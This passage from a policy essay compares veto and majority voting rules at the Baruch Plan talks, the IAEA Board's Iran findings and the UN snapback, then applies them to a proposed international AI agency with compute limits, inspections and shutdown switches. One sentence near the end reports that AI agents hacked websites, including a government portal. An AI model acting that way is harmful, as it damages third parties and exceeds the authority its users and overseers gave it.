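On 30 December 1946 ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for a report based on Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union had no veto in the Commission (Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place the vote in the Security Council). It didn't need a veto there, because the Commission could only make recommendations and no treaty could bind the Soviet Union without its signature.

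In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed an American draft resolution approving the Commission's plan. The Council then voted nine to none, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine abstaining, only to send the reports to the General Assembly. The Assembly endorsed the plan that November by 40 votes to 6, but by then nobody expected it to take effect.

### Whether the veto clause killed the plan

Baruch's clause would have required the Soviet Union to accept exactly what it had refused in 1944. The Soviet Union had only one ally among the Commission's twelve members, and a similar majority might one day have declared it a violator and ordered its punishment. Until the plan's final stage, only the United States would have had atomic bombs to use in that punishment. Gromyko attacked the clause repeatedly, and Baruch talked about it so much in public that he left himself little room to compromise.

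But Moscow would have had strong reasons to reject the plan even if Baruch had left the veto alone. It was to take effect in stages, beginning with a survey of raw materials inside the Soviet Union. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium resources and the state of its research, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could have stopped after the early stages having given up very little.

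Inspection was an even harder problem. The United States wanted enough access to be certain that the Soviet Union had no secret bomb programme. The Soviet government saw foreign inspectors with that much access as a military danger, because they could also report where Soviet industry was and how weak it was. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have satisfied both governments.

Many American officials were reluctant to give up the bomb. They thought they needed it to defend Europe against a larger Soviet army, and they expected their monopoly to last for years. The Soviet Union was already working hard on its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949.

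The later negotiations offer a rough way to separate the veto from these other obstacles. In December 1946 Molotov told a General Assembly committee that the unanimity rule would not apply to the work of inspection commissions, so no government could use a veto to obstruct them. In June 1947 Gromyko proposed an international control commission that would inspect atomic plants periodically. It would recommend action on any violation to the Security Council, where the veto would still apply.

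The Soviet government had therefore given up a veto over inspection, at least on paper, but kept one over punishment. The talks failed anyway. The majority thought periodic inspections of declared plants would miss undeclared ones, and the two sides still disagreed about who should own the plants and whether the Americans should disarm before or after controls were in place.

Zaidi and Dafoe go further and call the veto "strategically irrelevant", following Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann. These critics argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the other signatories could take any action, including war, without waiting for the Council. This is convincing for a Soviet or American violation, but less so for one by a smaller country with a powerful ally, because a veto could have protected that country from penalties well short of war. The critics also overlooked the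 value of legal authority, which Stalin tried to deny the Americans over Korea four years later.

If the veto was worthless, as the argument holds, it is also unclear why Moscow defended it. Part of the reason may be propaganda, which Zaidi and Dafoe think was both governments' main aim by the middle of 1946. Their account of Soviet motives is more tentative because they rely largely on American history, as historians have written much less about Soviet atomic diplomacy.

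Moscow's objection to losing its veto under the Baruch Plan was real, but it would probably have rejected the same plan with the veto left in. The rejection is therefore weak evidence that the Soviet Union would never join a body in which others could outvote it, and in 1957 it joined one, the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### How the IAEA won over the Soviet Union

President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the General Assembly in December 1953. Countries with nuclear material would give some of it to the agency, which would supply it to others for power, medicine and agriculture. The Soviet government first objected that the plan would do nothing about bombs, but it joined the negotiations in 1955. A conference of 81 states unanimously adopted the agency's Statute in October 1956, and the IAEA began work in Vienna in 1957.

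The Statute gave most decisions to a Board of Governors, which had 23 members at first and now has 35. Each year the outgoing Board designates some members of the next one, choosing the countries "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" in the world and in each region. The General Conference, in which all member states sit, elects the rest. There are now 13 designated seats and 22 elected ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have always been sure of designation, so they have permanent seats in practice, although the Statute does not name them.

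No governor has a veto. Each has one vote, and a simple majority of votes cast, excluding abstentions, decides most questions. The budget needs two-thirds. The governors can also require two-thirds for other kinds of question, but they decide this by simple majority. A single member therefore cannot block a proposal by first disputing what kind of question it is, the way the Soviet Union did with the double veto in the Security Council.

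The Soviet Union and its allies held only three of the 23 seats on the first Board. Moscow could accept this because the Board had very little power over it. IAEA inspectors could go only where a government had agreed to let them in, usually in return for nuclear help. The Soviet Union needed no help and agreed to no inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons had to open all their nuclear material to IAEA inspection, but the five recognized nuclear powers, which are also the five permanent members of the Security Council, did not. The Soviet Union later let inspectors into a few civilian plants of its own choosing.

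The Board's powers over everyone else are also modest. If inspectors find that a country has broken its agreement, they report to the Director General, who informs the Board. If the Board votes that the country is in "non-compliance", it calls on the country to correct the breach and reports the breach to all members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. The Board can also stop the Agency's help and ask for nuclear material back, and the General Conference can suspend the country's rights as a member by a two-thirds vote. Only the Security Council can order sanctions or force, and any of its permanent members can veto such a decision.

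The Soviet Union gave up little by joining, and staying out would have left the United States to decide who received nuclear technology. From the 1960s, both governments also wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and the Soviet Union was especially anxious about West Germany.

In 1961 the Soviet Union opposed the appointment of Sigvard Eklund, a Swedish physicist, as Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency because it wanted someone from a developing country. It lost the vote but stayed in the Agency, and Eklund held the post for twenty years. Also in 1961, the Soviet Union was refusing to accept any UN Secretary-General it could not approve.

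The United States was less patient when it lost a vote. In September 1982, a year after Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor, the General Conference narrowly rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. The Americans walked out and took no part in the Agency's work for several months, until it confirmed that Israel was still a full member. Their importance to the Agency gave them an informal veto, like the one the Soviet Union had in the dispute over its unpaid UN bills.

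### The Board's votes on Iran

Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a country without nuclear weapons, so it must open its nuclear material to inspection. In 2003 inspectors established that it had concealed work on enriching uranium for about eighteen years. Enrichment can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material. The Board has since found Iran in non-compliance twice and reported it to the Security Council twice.

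| Date | Board's decision | For | Against | Abstained | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Finds non-compliance, without yet reporting Iran to the Council | 22 | 1 | 12 | Both abstained |
| 4 February 2006 | Reports Iran to the Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | Both for |
| 12 June 2025 | Finds non-compliance again | 19 | 3 | 11 | Both against |
| 9 September 2026 | Reports Iran to the Council again | 23 | 3 | 8 | Both against |

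If Russia and China had held a Council-style veto on the Board, the first two decisions would still have passed, since abstaining does not block a resolution, but they could have stopped the other two. Majority rule therefore made a great difference to the Board's findings, but only after the great powers stopped agreeing about Iran.

The lack of a veto at the IAEA made much less difference to what followed a referral. After the 2006 referral, the Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. When Iran did not, the Council adopted several rounds of sanctions, all with Russian and Chinese support. The referral of September 2026 has led to nothing comparable. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis", and Council action is unlikely. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog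 board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) also cites Russian and Chinese opposition as the reason for doubting that new sanctions will follow.

One of the 35 governors could not vote that day because their country was behind on its dues. The Soviet Union had avoided a similar penalty in the General Assembly.

A majority finding can still seriously harm the country concerned. The second non-compliance finding against Iran came on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* (the Arms Control Association mistakenly dates it to June 2026). Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Israel had prepared the attack long before the vote, so the finding probably did not cause it, but it made the attack easier to justify. Iran suspended co-operation with the Agency later that month. It complained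 that the Agency had not condemned the strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

The Board could not restore the access its inspectors had lost. In June 2026 it demanded that Iran let them back in but did not make a referral (Associated Press, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, 2026). The September referral did not restore access either, and in the following quarter the Agency inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The Agency has not been able to check Iran's highly enriched uranium since the strikes of June 2025. Before losing track of the stockpile, it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short step from the 90 per cent used in weapons.

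Iran says that it cannot discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). It does not say that the Board lacked the votes. The United States and Israel have been at war with Iran again since February 2026. Members of an agency without a veto can outvote a country's allies, but inspectors still need that country to let them in.

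### How the snapback reversed the default

In July 2015 Iran agreed with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States to limit its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. The negotiators had to decide how to restore sanctions if Iran broke the agreement. Under the ordinary rule the Security Council would have to pass a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. The Western governments did not want to give up the existing sanctions on those terms.

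The negotiators' answer, nicknamed the "snapback", went into Security Council Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015. It worked in four steps:

1. A state that took part in the deal tells the Council that it believes Iran has seriously failed to keep its promises.
2. The Council then has 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the relief from sanctions. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
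3. This resolution needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member, like any other on a question of substance.
4. If the Council adopts it, the relief continues. If the Council does not, all the earlier sanctions return when the 30 days are over.

This reverses the usual default, because sanctions returned unless the Council voted to continue the relief. A Russian veto could not protect Iran, since it would have blocked that relief. To protect Iran, Russia needed nine votes and had to persuade the United States, Britain and France not to use their vetoes. Any of these three could restore the sanctions alone by notifying the Council and then vetoing continued relief. Germany could start the 30-day period but had no veto to block the relief.

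The snapback kept the veto but shifted the advantage it gave from Iran's defenders to its accusers. By Coleman's measure of the power to act, an ordinary proposal for sanctions would pass in only 2.6 per cent of the Council's possible voting patterns. Under the snapback, relief continues in those same patterns and sanctions return in the other 97.4 per cent.

Russia and China voted for this in 2015 because its scope was narrow. It applied to only one country, which was not a permanent member, and would expire after ten years, on 18 October 2025. It could only restore sanctions that both had already voted for, and it could not punish companies for contracts they had signed while those sanctions were lifted. Russia and China were agreeing in advance to a particular penalty for another country, but they were not accepting majority rule over enforcement action in general.

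### The snapback in use

The United States was the first to try the procedure. In August 2020 it notified the Council that Iran was in breach, although President Trump had pulled out of the deal in 2018. Thirteen of the other fourteen members objected, most of them arguing that a country that had left the deal could not use its procedures. The Council's president declined to put a resolution to a vote. In September the United States announced that the sanctions had returned, but almost every other government ignored the announcement.

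The reversed default was supposed to work without anyone's agreement, but the other governments first had to agree that the notice was valid, and nobody had the authority to decide that for them.

Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal, so they had a stronger claim when they gave notice on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran resumed talks with Washington, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium. Iran did not satisfy them. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported it, nine members opposed it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. A week later a Russian and Chinese resolution to extend the deal and the Council's deadline by six months also failed, by the same count.

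The Western powers did not need a veto either time, because their opponents were five votes short. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time. They include a freeze on Iranian assets abroad, a ban on arms deals and penalties for developing ballistic missiles.

Russia and China have refused to accept that this happened. They argued that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and skipped its procedure for settling disputes. The Europeans replied that they had begun that procedure in 2020 and that Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits for years. Anadolu reported that Russia later told the Council that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025, leaving no legal basis for discussing Iran's nuclear programme.

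The second argument depends on the first. Under the resolution, the October expiry would not take place if the old sanctions had already returned, and a valid European notice would have restored them three weeks before that date. If the notice was invalid, the expiry took place as Russia says.

### Sanctions without monitors

The dispute soon moved from whether the sanctions existed to whether anyone would monitor them. The return of the sanctions also revived a Council committee on Iran and a panel of independent experts to report violations, but Council members never reached the consensus needed to approve the experts. Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, reports that the Council had no panel for the whole year.

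On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate by a year. Eleven members voted in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution. The Russian ambassador called it "deeply flawed", arguing that the sanctions were illegal. Jennifer Locetta, the American deputy ambassador, said the experts would have exposed forbidden dealings between Iran and its partners, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

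Resolution 2231 reversed the default only for bringing the sanctions back. Appointing the experts and renewing their mandate still required positive decisions, which Russia and China could block. The two countries could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they could make them harder to enforce.

Britain told the General Assembly on 1 October that UN sanctions on Iran remained in force and bound every member (*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force*, 2026). Its ambassador admitted that the Council would find it harder to do its job without the panel. *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reported the same day that Washington was looking for a replacement. There is a precedent in North Korea, where a group of mostly Western governments took over the monitoring after Russia vetoed the UN panel in March 2024. Such a group can publish evidence,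 but Russia and China can dismiss it as the work of Iran's opponents more easily than they could a UN panel's.

The sanctions have not changed Iran's behaviour so far either. Iran said in September 2026 that it would accept verification again only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. It is hard to judge what the sanctions would have achieved in peacetime, because Iran has been at war for most of the year since they returned.

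### Findings and punishment

Moscow's behaviour over eighty years suggests that a great power will more readily let a majority decide whether a country has broken the rules than how to punish it. In 1947 it was willing to let a majority direct inspections but not penalties. It joined the IAEA, whose Board decides by majority whether a country has broken the rules, and has stayed despite losing votes. In Maggi and Morelli's terms, majority rule on such findings can be self-enforcing because the losing side gives up little by obeying it.

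Most of these findings concerned other countries, so they were an easy test for Russia. A harder one came in March 2022, when the Board voted 26 to 2, with five abstentions, to deplore the invasion of Ukraine and call on Russia to stop its actions against Ukrainian nuclear sites. Only Russia and China voted against. The Board passed further resolutions against Russia that autumn, after Russian troops had occupied the nuclear power station at Zaporizhzhia. Russia disobeyed the Board's demands and kept the power station, but it also kept its seat on the Board and allowed the Agency's staff to work at the site.

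Weaker states have sometimes tolerated less than Russia has. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April 1993. The following year the Board cut off the Agency's technical help to North Korea. This was a small penalty, since the country received very little help, but North Korea left the Agency within days. Unlike Russia, North Korea had inspectors at its reactor looking for evidence of a bomb programme, so even a finding against it threatened something it considered vital.

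The Agency's record may also owe something to the Security Council veto, even though the Agency has no veto of its own. Russia can accept losing a vote at the Agency because it can block sanctions in the Council. If a majority finding led automatically to punishment, a great power would have much more reason to fight the finding or stay out of the Agency. The snapback of sanctions on Iran is the closest that governments have come to such a link, and they made it work only by setting the penalty ten years in advance and ensuring that it could not apply to any permanent member.

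## Decision rules for an international AI agency

An international AI agency with real powers would have to restrain the United States and China, which lead the development of advanced AI and which it would most need as founders. The allies had the same difficulty with the Soviet Union in 1944. The drafters of the snapback could spare the permanent members because they were designing a penalty for Iran.

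### What the proposals say about voting

Early proposals often took the IAEA as their model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty to halt dangerous AI development, cited UN Secretary-General António Guterres's support for an AI agency similar to the IAEA. Guterres did not propose a voting rule. Under a copy of the IAEA's rules, the agency's board would find violations by majority, with no vetoes, but sanctions would be up to the Security Council, where the United States and China could each block them.

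Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the two leading powers make the decisions. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) could cause human extinction. Their agreement would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The United States and China would be the first members of its governing Executive Council, which could later admit other states with significant power over AI. To keep the agreement flexible, Scher and colleagues want as few parties as possible to have a say in changing it. In a council of two, a majority means both members, so each would have a veto even if the treaty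 did not mention one.

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, wants a group of democratic countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. AGI means AI that can do practically all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models the project on Intelsat, which created the first global network of communications satellites. Members would have votes in proportion to their investment. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, and eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would have 15 per cent between them. A simple majority would settle most questions. Major ones, such as what goals to train into the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes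 and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

With these shares, the United States could decide ordinary questions alone and block any proposal, because the other members together would have only 48 per cent. On major questions it would need at least five other founders, so any four of them could block it. The nine founders together would have 67 per cent of the votes, just over two-thirds. If one refused, the United States would probably need votes from later members.

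Companies could buy shares in the project but not vote, which could weaken this check. If they bought all of the 23 per cent set aside for later members, and the vote count excluded those shares, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent. That would give it a two-thirds majority by itself, and only the rule about the founders' agreement would restrain it.

Forethought defends the imbalance as the way to get most of the benefits of an international project. Other countries would have real influence over a few important decisions, and the United States would be more likely to accept the plan. China could join later but would not be a founder, because Forethought presumes that the United States would not accept it as one. Forethought's companion paper, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, proposes no voting rule and leaves voting shares and enforcement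 to future work.

An informal survey, *lit review of some international organisations*, traces weighted voting to bodies that managed commodity trade after the First World War. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank adopted it at the end of the Second World War.

Governments have signed an agreement for only one new international AI agency, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Cuba and Serbia as signatories. The United States did not sign.

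WAICO's Council decides by consensus. If consensus proves impossible, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, provided at least two-thirds of all members attend. With 29 members, if only the minimum of twenty attend and all of them vote, a decision needs fourteen votes, not the thirteen that the lawyer Magliveras (2026) calculates in an analysis of the agreement. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, when two members would be enough for a meeting. Both would have to agree, since one vote out of two is only half, so Magliveras is mistaken to worry that a single vote could decide a question.

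China therefore has no formal veto in WAICO, but it has little need of one. WAICO's functions are to match supply with demand, share good practice and align technical standards for civilian AI, not to inspect or punish anyone. The Soviet Union accepted majority voting at the IAEA for much the same reason. WAICO's rule also makes contested decisions difficult without giving any country a veto. If all 29 members vote, 20 must agree, which happens in 3.1 per cent of possible voting patterns, compared with 2.6 per cent for the Security Council.

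### American and Chinese positions in late 2026

President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). Chinese President Xi Jinping, who met Trump the same day, called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Xi's proposal was more co-operative, but he did not offer to let other governments vote on what Chinese companies may build.

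The two governments have made some narrower arrangements. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round planned for November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In an interview after the Shenzhen meeting, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead and that limits on chip sales to China would stay (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Ng reports that the dispute over chips remains unresolved (*Trump, Xi signal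 closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

None of these arrangements needs a voting rule, because each government can refuse to do anything more. Roosevelt's four policemen had no voting rule for the same reason. The talks are evidence that Washington and Beijing can discuss AI's dangers while competing over it, but we can learn very little from them about whether either would obey a board it could not block.

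### Why the founders might need a veto

Without a veto, the United States and China would let other countries decide the future of an industry that both consider vital. Most members of a large board would have no leading AI companies of their own. They could vote for strict limits without bearing any of the burden, or for sharing technology that American and Chinese companies had paid to develop. In Maggi and Morelli's terms, a voting rule without a veto would probably not be self-enforcing, because a government that expected to lose its lead in AI would gain more by defying the vote than by staying in the agency.

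The Soviet record supports this argument up to a point, but Stalin's change of mind at Yalta shows that a government's public refusal is a poor guide to the least it will accept. Trump also objects to international regulation as such, so a veto might not satisfy him. The United States stayed out of the League of Nations even though it would have had a veto there.

How much each power needs a veto also depends on who else sits on the board. The other founders in Forethought's plan are all allies or close partners of the United States, so it could expect to win most votes. China could expect the same in WAICO. If both powers joined the same board, they could not both have a friendly majority, so at least one would have reason to insist on a veto, and the other would be unlikely to accept less.

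The main objection to a veto in an AI agency is that the countries most likely to break the rules would be judging themselves. In 1945 the great powers expected the next threat to come from Germany or Japan, neither of which had a seat on the Council, so giving the victors a veto did not obviously defeat the Council's purpose. An AI agency would have no such outside enemy. Scher and colleagues describe most frontier AI development as centred in the United States and China. If each had a veto, the agency could enforce its rules strictly against every country except these two, which have the most AI development to restrain.

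Inis Claude's defence of the UN veto is also a reply to this objection. Thirteen governments could not make the United States or China shut down a data centre, whatever the agency's voting rule. Claude's argument works for penalties, but other decisions can be useful even if nobody can enforce them. An inspection could reveal one founder's secret project to the other while there was still time to respond. A veto might also protect a founder's friends, against whom the other members could enforce a decision. The argument for a veto is therefore much stronger for some of the agency's decisions than for others.

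### A fifteen-seat board

Suppose the agency, like the present Security Council, has a board of fifteen and needs nine votes to impose a penalty. The members can vote yes or no in 2¹⁵, or 32,768, patterns. With no veto, a penalty passes in the 9,949 patterns that have at least nine yes votes.

If the United States and China each have a veto, a penalty passes only if both vote yes, along with at least seven of the other thirteen members. Those thirteen can vote in 8,192 ways, and exactly half of these, 4,096, include seven or more yes votes. With five vetoes, a penalty needs yes votes from all five holders and at least four of the other ten members, which can happen in 848 ways.

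Under a reversed default like the snapback's, a penalty would take effect unless nine members, including both founders, voted to stop it. They would stop it in the same 4,096 voting patterns, and it would take effect in the other 28,672.

The last column of the table covers a dispute between the founders, in which the accuser supports the penalty, the accused opposes it and the other thirteen could vote either way.

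| Rule | Penalty takes effect, all patterns | Penalty takes effect, one founder against the other |
|---|---|---|
| Nine votes to impose, no veto | 30.4% | 29.1% |
| Nine votes to impose, two vetoes | 12.5% | 0% |
| Nine votes to impose, five vetoes | 2.6% | 0% |
| Nine votes to stop, no veto | 69.6% | 70.9% |
| Nine votes to stop, including both founders | 87.5% | 100% |

These figures, like the earlier ones for the Security Council, treat every vote as a coin toss. They make two vetoes look much less harmful than five, which is probably right for disputes about other countries. But in a dispute between the founders, two vetoes block a penalty as completely as five.

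The rule in the bottom row has the opposite problem. Once the procedure had started, either founder could guarantee a penalty against the other by refusing to stop it. Neither would be likely to accept being exposed to this. An abstention rule would be more moderate. If the accused founder could not vote and nine votes were still needed, its abstention would have the same effect as an ordinary vote against, so the penalty would pass in 29.1 per cent of patterns.

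Letting more states into the governing council, as Scher and colleagues suggest, would make it harder for the council to act if each newcomer received a veto. On the fifteen-seat board, a third veto holder would reduce the power to act from 12.5 to 7.7 per cent, and a fourth would reduce it to 4.5 per cent.

### Limits, inspections, findings and penalties

No treaty binds a country that has not signed it, so the founders would have to agree on the agency's first technical limits with or without a veto. A veto matters more for later changes. Maggi and Morelli's model supports majority votes on technical matters. But although a limit on training looks technical, the founders would treat it as a question of national security, because it determines how powerful a system each country's companies may build.

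A fixed limit on training computation loosens in practice as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI of a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a system that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the start. They would restrict research on algorithms to slow this down. If some research continued despite the restrictions, a veto over changes to the limit would favour whichever founder wanted looser rules.

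A reversed default could help here too. The treaty could lower the limit by a fixed amount every year unless both founders agreed to keep it unchanged. Russia and China accepted the snapback partly because they knew in advance exactly what it could do, and a published timetable would offer similar certainty. But a founder that was behind might insist on every reduction just to hold back the leader.

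A veto is hardest to justify over inspections. Molotov gave up a Soviet veto over them in 1946, at least on paper. But a founder with a veto over penalties could still stop an inspection from leading to enforcement.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States, Russia and China have all joined, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another. The inspection goes ahead by default unless three-quarters of the Convention's Executive Council vote within twelve hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision. No government used the procedure in the Convention's first 25 years, so it is unclear whether a great power would admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues would also protect the right of the United States and China to gather information independently, without needing a vote.

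The nuclear record is more encouraging on findings about third countries. Russia and China lost the IAEA votes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 but stayed on the Board, and Washington and Beijing could probably tolerate similar defeats at an AI agency. There is little evidence about findings against the great powers themselves, but Russia kept its seat after the Board condemned its conduct at Ukrainian nuclear sites. That suggests a majority could find against a founder without driving it out, as long as the finding didn't trigger automatic punishment. The accused member should not vote on the finding, although permanent members of the Security Council have mostly ignored the Charter's abstention rule.

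The voting rule for penalties depends heavily on the target. A founder would almost certainly demand a veto over sanctions against itself, as Stalin did. The agency might avoid this problem by allowing each founder to suspend its own limits if a majority found that the other had broken theirs. Acheson and Lippmann thought the Baruch Plan's signatories could respond to a violation similarly. This penalty would need no further vote, but it would restart the race that the agency existed to prevent. A founder that had tired of the agreement might even welcome an excuse to abandon its limits.

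Scher and colleagues would use export controls and economic sanctions against other countries and, if those failed, would act to disrupt a dangerous project. An ordinary veto would be most harmful here, because either founder could use it to protect a friend, as the United States has protected Israel and Russia has protected Syria. A penalty agreed in advance, such as cutting off the supply of AI chips, could take effect unless the board voted to stop it. The inspectors' mandate would likewise have to continue unless the board voted to end it. Otherwise a founder could end it with a veto, as Russia and China did with the panel on Iran.

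### How far the UN comparison holds

AI can move faster than the Security Council, whose members spent almost three weeks redrafting one resolution on the Strait of Hormuz. A month's delay would matter little for the gradual progress that Scher and colleagues describe, since training would become only about 9 per cent more efficient in that time. But a dangerous training run could finish within the month, and an accident could be over in hours. According to Hürriyet Daily News, OpenAI's agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and other laboratories then reported similar incidents.

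An agency would therefore need an official who could order a temporary halt before the board met. The halt would stand unless the board lifted it. Great powers might object to that official as strongly as Khrushchev objected to a single UN Secretary-General.

The comparison is weaker still because most AI development takes place in private companies, as Magliveras points out, whereas the American government owned every atomic bomb in the world in 1946. A government that voted for a limit on AI would still have to impose it on those companies by law. The voting rule would also affect how they lobbied. To block a decision, a company would have to persuade only its own government if that government had a veto, but it would have to keep seven governments from voting yes if nine of fifteen votes were enough.

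It may also be harder to tell who is breaking the rules. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could detect large training runs, because these need thousands of expensive, specialized chips. They would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025. Given current technology, they want inspectors to have physical access to the chips. Research on better algorithms leaves much less to inspect, so they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to detect it.

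IAEA inspectors can weigh and sample uranium when they have access. An AI board would more often have to vote on secret reports that its members could not check. Governments would be tempted to side with their allies, and the loser could more easily dismiss the majority's finding as political. A technical panel could limit the damage by publishing its evidence before the vote, but some of that evidence would be company secrets.

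In one respect, AI could make votes easier to enforce than they are at the UN. Forethought proposes encrypting its project's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and dividing them among the founders. If this proved technically possible, nobody could use the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. A member that lost the vote could not carry on alone, whereas Maggi and Morelli assume a sovereign state always can.

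Forethought would also give every founder access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. If each founder could use them alone, New Zealand would have a more powerful veto than any in the voting rules. But the switches might not work against the United States, because half the data centres would be there.

An AI agency might have two members with vetoes, rather than five like the Security Council. Two governments can agree more easily than five, and if they did, they could probably bring most other countries along, as Scher and colleagues expect. But the agency would depend entirely on the relationship between those two governments, and a quarrel over Taiwan or chip exports could stop its work on everything else. The other countries would also have no protection if the two agreed to exempt themselves.

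The United States and China are not equally placed either. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI, and Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own chips. The United States would therefore give up more than China if both had to stop at the same point, and it might demand extra rights in return. Baruch's plan had a similar imbalance, at the Soviet Union's expense.

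### Changing a founding veto later

Evatt's warning that the great powers would hold their veto "in perpetuity" has been right so far. In 1955 the General Assembly agreed in principle to hold a conference to review the Charter, but it never set a date. Later amendments enlarged the Council but left the veto unchanged, and Britain and France still have theirs although they have lost their empires.

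The balance of power in AI could change much faster than that. A veto for the United States and China might reflect their importance when they signed the treaty but not ten years later. Scher and colleagues would make their agreement easy to amend by involving few parties. This would work only while the founders agreed, because in a council of two each could block any proposal to reduce its own power.

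*Thoughts on AGI and world government* recommends giving countries fixed voting power under an explicitly temporary arrangement. Forethought's draft treaty does this by requiring members to make permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

Intelsat itself provides a precedent. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes under an interim agreement of 1964. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped each member's share at 40 per cent. Other countries had won a real reduction in American power without a crisis.

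However, they were negotiating about telephone and television links, and launching satellites first did not make the United States overwhelmingly stronger. A country that controlled AGI might be far more powerful when the talks began than when it had promised to hold them. The outcome would also depend on what happened if the talks failed. If the temporary rules continued, a country with 52 per cent of the votes would have little reason to compromise. If the rules lapsed, every member would bargain under the threat of having no agreement.

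The treaty could also make the veto alone expire after ten years unless two-thirds of the members voted to renew it. The founders would then need other countries' support to keep their veto, instead of being able to block its removal. They might still leave rather than lose it, and WAICO, for example, lets members withdraw with a year's notice. An expiry date can also encourage a government to use a power before it disappears. Britain, France and Germany, for example, started the snapback against Iran 51 days before their right to do so was due to expire.

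It would be easier to keep the founders' veto narrow from the start than to narrow it later. Within six days in June 1945, Moscow gave up its demand for a veto over discussion, but nobody has since managed to remove any of the vetoes that went into the Charter.
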